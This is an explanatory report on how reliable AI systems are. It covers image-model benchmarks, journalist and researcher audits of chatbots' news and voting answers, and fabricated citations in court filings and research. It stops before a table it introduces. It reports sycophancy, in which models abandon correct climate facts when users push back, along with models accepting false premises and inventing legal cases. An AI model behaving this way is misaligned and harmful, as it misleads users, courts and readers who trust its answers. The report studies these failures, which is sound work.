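*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) reports informal tests made soon after the system's release. A feature named in the caption usually appeared somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object. In these tests, the system also had trouble with grammar, including negation and anaphora (working out what a word such as "it" refers to). *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reported that the system could draw both meanings of an ambiguous noun, so a request for a bat might produce the animal and a baseball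 bat in one picture.

Conwell and Ullman (2022) ran a more systematic test in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They chose eight physical relations, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven that involve an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation they made five prompts by randomly drawing from 12 objects and agents, with a few restrictions to keep the prompts sensible. They kept the first 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all. Each of 169 participants saw the pictures for ten prompts and selected every picture that matched its prompt.

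Participants accepted 22.2% of the pictures on average (95% confidence interval 18.3% to 26.6%). They accepted 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for relations involving agents. Conwell and Ullman suspect that people judged the second group generously, since a picture of one robot touching another might pass for "helping". CLIP's similarity scores correlated only 0.39 with the participants' verdicts.

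Participants accepted 87% of the pictures for "child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 also drew a spoon in a cup easily but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman conclude that its successes came from familiar combinations rather than a grasp of the relation. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how common each combination was in the training data. Participants also judged only DALL-E 2's pictures, so it is unclear how often they would have accepted a competent artist's drawing of a monkey touching an iguana.

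*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) repeated the basic test with DALL-E 3. Agreement rose for every relation tested, including from below 40% to above 80% for "on", "near" and "in".

### What current models get right and wrong

Newer models have largely overcome DALL-E 2's trouble with simple combinations of objects and colours. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts about one or two kinds of object, with colours, positions and counts from two to four. When Kamath and colleagues had people judge the pictures, Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 42.5% right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, got 96.7% right when a language model first expanded the prompts.

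Longer prompts are still difficult. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Human raters scored Qwen-Image, from the Chinese company Alibaba, highest, judging 85.3% of its elements correct but only 35.8% of its whole pictures. Much of this gap arises because a picture is correct only if all its elements are. If every element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of the pictures would be fully correct. Accuracy also varied by type of element, as Qwen-Image drew 99% of the requested objects but got only 60% of their relative positions right.

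Hu and colleagues' GenOlympiad is harder still. Its 801 prompts include requests for 23 dice that add up to 131 and for a page of 12 rhyming lines, each ending in "-ation". The table shows the percentage of pictures that met every requirement, overall and in four of the test's nine areas.

| Model | Written text | World knowledge | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | All nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
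| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI, 2025) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | 30.4 | 6.8 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google, 2025) | 41.5 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 65.4 | 27.5 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

OpenAI's models have improved greatly at producing written text in images, which DALL-E 2 could hardly do. A page of rhymes is much harder to produce than the two-word sign that DALL-E 2 got wrong, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would misspell a short sign. Large numbers of objects, complicated spatial arrangements and human bodies remain difficult. *HumanBench*, a test with 35,000 images, found disfigured people and counting errors in the output of six leading models.

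Models have improved slowly on prompts that test world knowledge. These prompts depend on facts such as a country's flag or the time difference between two countries, so they come closest to testing whether a picture is true. Some also ask for current information, such as today's air quality, which a model can't know without looking it up. GPT-6 Astra had internet access, which may account for part of its lead. For each prompt, this language model wrote a web page with code that drew the picture.

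When Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that require working something out first, such as the dice, the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. The image model could apparently draw many of these scenes once another model had worked out what to show. On prompts about space and 3D, however, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

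These results predate OpenAI's Images 2.6. The scores are also a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, because Hu and colleagues chose prompts that are difficult for leading models.

### How TrustGen tests truthfulness

TrustGen, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues designed to keep generating new cases, tests image models for "truthfulness", which they define as following the user's request precisely. This report calls that faithfulness. Under their definition, a picture with the Eiffel Tower on the wrong bank of the Seine would count as truthful if the prompt had asked for it.

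To create the test's prompts, a program samples from lists of things, attributes and relations according to how common each item is in the real world, and arranges the results into a sequence of keywords. A language model turns the keywords into a natural request. Two checks keep the prompts varied, and the program records what it has used so that later versions of the test can avoid repeats. A vision model then answers TIFA-style questions about each picture. Each "yes" scores 1 point and each "no" scores 0, and the final score is the average. A picture can therefore earn most of the points even if the relation between its objects is wrong.

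DALL-E 3 had the highest truthfulness score, ahead of several open models. All the models did worse on prompts with several objects. People who examined the pictures found that the models often put objects in a scene without connecting them as the prompt required, or drew the main object well and neglected the rest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

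TrustGen also tests image models for safety, fairness, robustness and privacy. In the safety test, prompts ask for violent, sexual or otherwise harmful pictures, and a model loses points for each one it produces. DALL-E 3 scored 94 out of 100 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 47. Following the prompt lowers a model's score in the safety test but raises it in the test of whether images match their prompts, so an overall trust score is hard to read as a measure of correctness.

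### Saturated tests and disagreeing judges

GenEval went from useful to misleading in about two years. It finds objects with a detector trained on ordinary photographs and uses CLIP to identify colours. Kamath and colleagues found that its score was within 2.4 points of human judgement for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. That error is much larger than the gains of two or three points that papers often report as progress.

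The error also changes the ranking. With the original prompts, people judged 93.1% of Gemini's pictures correct, 92.4% of Qwen-Image's and 87.7% of those from Bagel, another 2025 model. On GenEval, Gemini came last of the three with 75.4%, behind Qwen-Image with 81.4% and Bagel with 78.8%.

Some of these mistakes occur when a picture is correct but unusual. *Echo-4o* (2025) reports that GenEval's detector often rejects a green hotdog because it does not associate hotdogs with that colour. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 (83.7%) correct. Because this compares one model's judgements with another's, it is better evidence that they disagree than that GPT-5.5 is right.

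Newer judges may go out of date in the same way. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three vision models from 2024 and 2025. Each model's scores matched human judgments well for images from generators older than the model, but less well for images from newer generators. Asking about one element at a time reduced the decline. They advise against using judges such as GPT-4o, because the test can't be repeated if the owner changes or withdraws the model.

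Hu and colleagues require the vision model that judges a picture to mark the objects its answer depends on. To count dice, for example, the model draws a box around each one and checks the boxes, and an ordinary program counts them. On 117 questions of this kind, agreement with people rose from 68.4% to 91.5%. If the model can't mark the objects reliably, the test drops that picture from the score. This happened more often with weaker image generators, so their scores may be too high if many of the dropped pictures were failures.

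A test also has to be hard enough to distinguish between models, and its makers decide how hard it is. GPT-Image-2 scored 74.6% on GenExam, which covers school and university subjects such as biology and music, but 10.2% on GenOlympiad, although both tests require every part of a picture to be right. *WeGenBench* (2026), a new benchmark, cites T2I-CompBench, HRS-Bench, OneIG-Bench and Qwen-Image-Bench among the alternatives. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* that researchers had not systematically measured how much the choice of prompts, human ratings and tasks affects the results.

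Even perfect judges would not produce a single ranking of models, because the best-looking pictures are not always the most correct. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the beauty of pictures from 0 to 10. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 5.51 and GPT-6 Astra scored 4.61, but Astra met all the requirements of a prompt nearly three times as often. An advertiser might reasonably choose GPT-Image-2.5 for its looks, while a textbook publisher might choose Astra for its accuracy.

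## Audits of chatbots as the public uses them

The question tests described so far mostly examine a model on its own, often without web search. The public uses a product that combines a model with a search system, background instructions and filters, each of which can change the answer. Auditors therefore question the products, or something close to them, and grade the replies. Broadcasters, universities, charities and companies have published such audits since 2025. Their headline failure rates range from under 5% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

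### News answers graded by journalists

In 2025, 7% of online news consumers, and 15% of those under 25, got news from AI chatbots, according to DW. That October, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, one of the largest audits of chatbots' answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service. Their criteria included accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, and giving context.

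They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as hallucinated or outdated information, affected 20%. The 45% includes answers with no major accuracy problem, so it is not the share of answers that were false. If every major accuracy problem also counted as a significant issue, these answers made up 25% of the total. Someone reading one of them might have been unable to trace a claim, or might have mistaken a commentator's opinion for a fact.

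Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, called the failings "systemic, cross-border, and multilingual". The audit supports this well, because separate teams in many countries found the same kinds of problem. It is less informative about whether chatbots are worse than alternatives such as search results or newspaper articles, because the journalists would have to grade those by the same criteria to compare them.

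The graders also had a stake in the result, because public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and chatbots draw on their journalism. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues report in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) that the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its website and has threatened legal action against Perplexity, one of the four products. Journalists are well qualified to find errors in news, but some criteria, such as context, leave room for judgement, and a strict grader can raise the failure rate considerably.

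### Same-day news and the search behind it

Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, asked questions with a single right answer, which leaves less to the grader's judgement. On 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top stories from six BBC services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to turn each day's stories into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, or 2,100 in all. Each question asked for a specific detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and offered four wrong options close to the truth. Six models answered all the questions with web search switched on.

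Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0%, but this difference means little because Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and its older and smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 69.0%. These are high scores for questions about events that the BBC had typically reported within the previous day. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test that used weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024.

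Removing the answer options lowered accuracy from 86.9% to about 70% when the researchers asked the same questions both ways on one day in April. Accuracy fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o-mini, and the models' ranking stayed the same. People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five possible answers, so the lower figure is closer to their experience.

The researchers also repeated the US & Canada questions with web search switched off. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. Even these scores overstate what the models knew, because guessing at random among five options gets 20% right. A model that knew 46% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

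With search on, most errors began with the search. Three AI models classified all 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the product had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7%, it had answered from a different source on the same subject. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the right source. The three models agreed on just over half of the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between the two search failures combined (71.5%) and misreading (3.3%) is too large for that to matter much.

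Some of the answers taken from a different source may be correct. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language shipping sources put the figure at 10 to 12%. Models that gave the higher figure were marked wrong. The scoring measures agreement with the BBC article, and nobody checked which number is right.

The choice of the BBC may also have affected the ranking. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, and GPT-5 did so in 0.2%. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the difference partly reflects how far each company complies with the BBC's restrictions on automated access. A product could therefore score lower because its company respects those restrictions, although the facts the BBC reported were often available elsewhere.

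### Voting rules and public services

Questions about official rules pose a different difficulty from questions about news, because old versions of a rule stay on the web after it changes. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested chatbots on such questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism. In June 2026 they asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 were questions an ordinary voter might ask, and five were based on false or misleading claims. For the ordinary questions, analysts compared the replies with full answers they had compiled from official sources.

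In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise wrong. GPT-5.5 did best with 89%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%, while the other four scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November instead of 3 November. All the models except Gemini gave the deadline for Arizona voters to resolve a problem with their signature as five business days after the election. The rule for 2026 is five calendar days, so a voter who relied on the answer could have missed the deadline.

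The analysts graded strictly, marking an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, for example by missing a required step. They also picked states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and warn against reading the results as a national average.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, ran a comparable test with about 22,000 prompts about public services. The ODI found that the quality of the answers varied greatly, with a "long tail" of poor ones. When the researchers gave the models examples to follow, the replies became shorter and less accurate and relied more on information that the government's website does not support. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that smaller models often did about as well as large commercial ones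 such as ChatGPT.

### Questions built on a false premise

Users often get details wrong in their questions, and a good answer has to correct those errors. ISD's results on this look reassuring. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones.

Suzgun and colleagues got much worse results. Over four days, they changed one detail in questions about US and Canadian news. For example, the BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation and offered 53% as an option. A sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", let the model reject the question. The table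 gives the results for 100 altered questions per model.

| Model | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On unaltered questions from the same days, the four models scored between 88% and 96%. Random guessing among six options would get about 17% right, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance.

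The middle column probably matters more to someone chatting with one of these products, because a user who sees the problem mentioned in a reply at least learns that something is wrong with the question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet often identified the problem in its reasoning but still picked a wrong option, so by this measure it failed on 22% of the questions rather than 54%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, which is bad by either measure. The questions were few, all in English and deliberately subtle, so the scores are weak evidence of how often chatbots leave real users' mistakes uncorrected.

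The two audits probably differ because of what a search turns up. ISD used well-known claims, such as voting by noncitizens and tampering with voting machines, which many news organisations have fact-checked, so a chatbot that rejected one may simply have found the fact-check. Suzgun and colleagues invented their errors, so no web page existed to correct them. ISD's own results also fit this explanation. The models did better on specific claims about past election fraud than on vaguer concerns, and five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

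NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online in January. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard uses the report to invite business, so it benefits from a high figure. Each claim also accounts for a tenth of the result, so choosing different claims could change it considerably.

Chatbots can fail to correct even a mundane false premise. When the consumer group Which? asked about a £25,000 allowance for ISAs, a British type of tax-free savings account, neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out that the limit is £20,000, according to TechRound.

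### Giving way when the user disagrees

In all these tests the model gets one question and gives one answer. Conversations go on longer, and users sometimes object to a correct answer. If the model then changes its answer to agree with the user, researchers call this sycophancy.

UNESCO and University College London (UCL) tested for this in a report on climate information, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The whole project covered up to 33 models, nine datasets and 656 questions on climate policy, according to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026). When nobody argued with them, the best models answered between 88% and 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that climate scientists judged their longer explanations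 comparable to PhD-level work.

The models did worse when a question required more reasoning. Even the strongest models got only 71% to 77% right when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. On questions about whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%. Guessing among the three options would average 33.3%.

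To test for sycophancy, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented made-up evidence. All 15 models gave up correct answers, and some even denied that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points. If that fall consists of abandoned answers, the models kept most of their correct answers, and simple disagreement accounts for roughly 25 to 28 of the points lost, with claimed expertise and invented evidence adding only a few more. The models usually gave up correct answers without being offered an argument, so a user who is merely surprised by an answer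 could easily trigger this.

A model that never changed its answers would have scored perfectly on this test, even though it would keep its wrong answers when users correctly objected. A fuller test would also challenge wrong answers and count how often the models corrected them. It would also repeat some questions without any objection, because a model sometimes changes its answer by chance.

De la Fuente and colleagues describe their results on election claims as a best case, partly because they sent only one message per conversation. Suzgun and colleagues see something similar to sycophancy in their false-premise test, where models took the user's version of events as fact and looked for material to fit it. The two weaknesses could easily combine, since a user who believes a false premise is likely to repeat it when the chatbot objects.

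### The same question on different days

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks in 2026, because asking a question once can't show whether the product would give the same answer tomorrow. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers graded the repeated answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance on questions that matter to democracy.

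Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The main weaknesses were outdated information and errors on rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, where several models gave a single answer for the whole UK. Models also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. A few answers clearly failed the consistency test, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

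Asking a chatbot the same question every day reveals errors that a single test would usually miss. If it answers correctly 99% of the time, and each day's answer is independent of the others, an auditor has a 1% chance of seeing an error on any one day but about a 51% chance of seeing at least one over 70 days. Google DeepMind has built a test for this problem that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

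If a chatbot's answer changes from Sunday to Monday, the cause may be chance, different search results or an overnight update to the product. To tell these causes apart, an auditor would have to ask the question several times on the same day and record the pages the search returned. The cause makes little difference to a user who got the wrong answer on Sunday.

A chatbot's overall score can stay steady from day to day even if it gives different people different answers to the same question. In the audit by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5's daily score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which is about how much the score of a model that gets 85% right would vary just from drawing 150 new questions each day.

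The wording of a question also affects what the answer includes. In Utah, voters write a four-digit identification number on their postal ballots, but officials can count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When ISD asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the alternative. The models could evidently find the information but often left it out when they were not asked about it directly.

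### Differences between languages

Every model that Suzgun and colleagues tested did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. Accuracy in Arabic, Russian, Turkish and French was within 2.4 points of accuracy in English, so only Hindi showed a large drop.

The gap between Hindi and the other languages seems to come mainly from search. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Without search, their accuracy in Hindi was near 60%, about the same as in English. Search improved accuracy less in Hindi than in any other language, and by only 15 points for GPT-5. If the models had trouble understanding Hindi, the gap should have appeared without search too.

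Part of the gap may come from the design of the audit. All the queries came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages more than it would for a user in Delhi. BBC Hindi also runs more local stories, on which the models did worse in every language. Comparing stories on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not remove it.

The UNESCO and UCL researchers tested five models in 13 languages. Accuracy averaged 88.6% in English and was similar in Spanish, French and Portuguese. It fell to 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The models got nearly twice as many answers wrong in Swahili as in English.

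ISD found a much larger gap for Spanish, with 55% of answers accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. The subject probably explains the different results. Climate science is the same in every country and widely covered in Spanish, while a state's election rules may be described in full only in English. ISD also required complete answers, and incomplete or unclear ones accounted for about 64% of the gap. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete and accurate answer 42% of the time in Spanish and 77% in English.

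### Why the headline rates differ

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 prompts on news topics to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and reported that 90% of the answers about the US midterm elections were flawed. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* defines a flawed answer as one with a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a state-controlled foreign outlet. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). More than half of the election answers were therefore counted as flawed even though the graders found no factual error in them.

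The table sets the main results side by side.

| Audit | Who or what graded the answers | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, news | Journalists | Any significant issue, including sourcing and context | 45% |
| The same | Journalists | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, same-day news | A program that checked the chosen option | Wrong option | 4% to 31%, depending on the model |
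| de la Fuente and colleagues, voting rules in English | Analysts, with help from a model | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |
| The same | Analysts, with help from a model | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| Forum AI, all topics | AI judges | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| Forum AI, elections | AI judges | Factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% |

In the three audits with two rows, the failure rate under one definition of failure is at least double the rate under the other, though Forum AI's two rows also cover different topics. Sourcing has an especially large effect on the rate. An answer can cite China's state news agency for a true statement or a respected newspaper for a false one. Forum AI gave Claude the best average score for source quality but found a factual error in 41% of its answers. ISD found no clear relationship between accuracy and the number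 or type of citations, except that answers without citations were much less accurate. Reporting sourcing and accuracy separately, as the EBU also does, is more useful than combining them.

The graders differ too. Forum AI calibrated its AI judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. Disagreement on the remaining one judgement in seven or so is a large margin for deciding whether an answer leans to one side. It matters less for gross errors, such as Gemini's statement that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67% when the approved average increase was about 22%. Forum AI also has a commercial interest, since it promotes its own technology as a way to find such problems. Full Fact has a milder interest, since it develops AI tools and campaigns for the kind of independent scrutiny that its audit provides.

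Results also depend on which version of a product the auditors test. ISD used the free default models, while Suzgun and colleagues included more expensive ones. GPT-5 scored 16 points higher than GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that a subscriber may get better answers than someone on a free plan. But a higher price does not guarantee better answers, since Gemini 3 Flash slightly outscored the larger Gemini 3 Pro.

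The difficulty of the questions can matter more than any of this. OpenAI's models failed on 9% of Forum AI's prompts (counting only factual errors), 11% of ISD's ordinary English questions, 15% of the same-day news questions and 81% of those with a false premise. The versions varied, but the 15% and the 81% are both for GPT-5. The rankings also change, with OpenAI's model first in the audits by Forum AI and ISD but second to last in the one by Suzgun and colleagues.

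### From an audit to an error rate for ordinary use

Auditors tend to choose questions that matter or are likely to cause trouble. To estimate how often a chatbot misleads its users, they would also need to know how common each kind of question is. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of well-formed questions wrong and 60% of those with a false premise. If 2% of users' questions contain a false premise, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 6%. If 20% do, it is 16%. None of these audits measured the mix of questions that users ask, so they don't give the error rate in ordinary use.

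The way auditors reach a product can also affect the results. ISD questioned five of the six models it tested through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), which may lack instructions and safeguards that the public apps have. Meta has no comparable interface, so the analysts typed their questions into its chatbot by hand, and its results are not strictly comparable with the others. Suzgun and colleagues also used APIs, with the companies' own search tools switched on. The auditors mostly started without the earlier conversations and stored preferences that may change the answers real users get.

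Products also change faster than auditors can publish. Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-5 in February 2026, but by June, when ISD collected its answers, OpenAI's default model was GPT-5.5. ISD published its audit in September, ahead of an election in November. Its researchers note that OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships with Democracy Works, which provides voting information, and that the June answers may not reflect any resulting improvements. A voter in November may have got better answers than the audit suggests, or may have asked about a rule that had changed since the audit.

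Even an exact error rate would not show whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed, because the other sources people use contain errors too. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) compares chatbots with people's own searches and finds that both increase political knowledge equally well. A chatbot can therefore get a noticeable share of its answers wrong and still teach its users as much about politics as searching would.

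## Fabricated citations in courts and research

The audits above graded answers to testers' prompts. Court files and journals contain errors that people copied from model output and published or filed under their own names. Invented citations are the clearest of these errors, because they can be identified by checking whether the cited case or paper exists. Checking whether a real source supports the claim is much harder, and most counts leave that out.

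### Why citations are easy to invent

A citation combines a regular form with arbitrary details. A citation to a US court case includes the names of two parties, a volume of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. A model trained on many thousands of these can easily reproduce the pattern, but it can't work out a page number from the subject of a case. Theory predicts that models will get arbitrary facts like this wrong.

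Invented citations also borrow names from real ones. ChatGPT once made up a 2018 appeal decision called "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co." UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that there is a real Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings, which has nothing to do with airlines. Invented papers are often attributed to real researchers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a non-existent paper's listed authors could be matched to real people, those people had published 68.8% more than the authors in comparable real citations. A familiar name is therefore weak evidence that a reference is genuine.

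### Mata v. Avianca

The Varghese case comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers had only a limited subscription for legal research, so they used ChatGPT to help them oppose the airline's motion to dismiss. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations.

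When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them. They submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated and which contained further false citations. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two of them and their firm, as much for their conduct after the challenge as for the original mistake. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

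Castel attached a copy of the fake Varghese decision to the ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first included the decision's full text and linked the citations in it, some of which led to other fake cases. According to UNC Law Library, both replaced the text with an image within days. By June 2026, only one other court had cited Varghese, in a ruling that warned about fabricated cases.

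### What the trackers count

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. An entry can record a warning or a penalty, and a case with several false citations counts as one entry. The database omits filings that no judge remarked on.

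The list had 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), and 1,455 a year later. It reached 1,598 cases worldwide on 9 June 2026, of which 496 involved licensed lawyers, according to American Legal Blogger (2026). The US figure at the start of June was 1,058, according to UNC Law Library. By then, Lexis had attached its own warning about suspect citations to 889 US decisions and Westlaw to 797, so the tracker's count is plausible.

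*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this decline comes from delay in adding cases to the list. The list grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 fourth-quarter cases, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older decisions. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as more cases are found. But additions of any date also slowed, from about six a day in late May and early June to just over three a day in the autumn, so delay probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

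Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. That is plausible, but *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), found that legal hallucination rates did not fall consistently from one GPT model to the next. It also found that newer models cite more cases per document, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in the database on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 12 October. Only 117 of the lawyer entries name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product made for lawyers. The court flagged a professional sanction in 116 of the 587, and the median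 sum was $3,000 among entries that had one.

A barrister's list of UK AI hallucination cases and fake citations reached 100 entries in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of them to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their teams. Lee includes suspected and disputed incidents and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

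### Why the counts give no error rate

These records prove that invented material gets past trained professionals and into important documents. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. UNC Law Library says its own reading of the cases has the same limit, since it sees only those where someone was caught and the court reported it.

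The count can also rise while models improve. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 2% contain an invented case, and courts catch and report a quarter of those. The tracker gains 50 entries. The next year lawyers file 20,000 such briefs, only 1% contain an invented case, and courts catch and report half. The tracker gains 100 entries, although each brief is half as likely to contain an invented case.

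Stanford CIS analysed 114 US cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may check less, use AI more, or be caught more often. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. That may be right about detected cases, but the database can't show how many cases went undetected.

### What tests of academic references found

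Researchers can measure how often a model's references are wrong by asking it for some and looking up each one. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, did this in June 2025 with GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. They asked it for a general and a specialised literature review on each of three mental disorders, and the six reviews contained 176 references. GPT-4o had invented 35 of them (19.9%). Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45.4%) had at least one wrong detail. The other 77, or 44% of all the references, had no errors.

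The model invented 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less than depression. This fits the theory that models make more errors on facts that rarely appear in their training data. But the study had only one review of each type per disorder, and references within a review are not independent, so the differences are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. A working link does not prove that a reference is real. Of the 33 invented references with a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code for a publication, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article.

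*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, using 69 passages and 24,518 responses. The table shows five of the models. The last column is the number of invented references divided by the number of responses in which the model did not decline.

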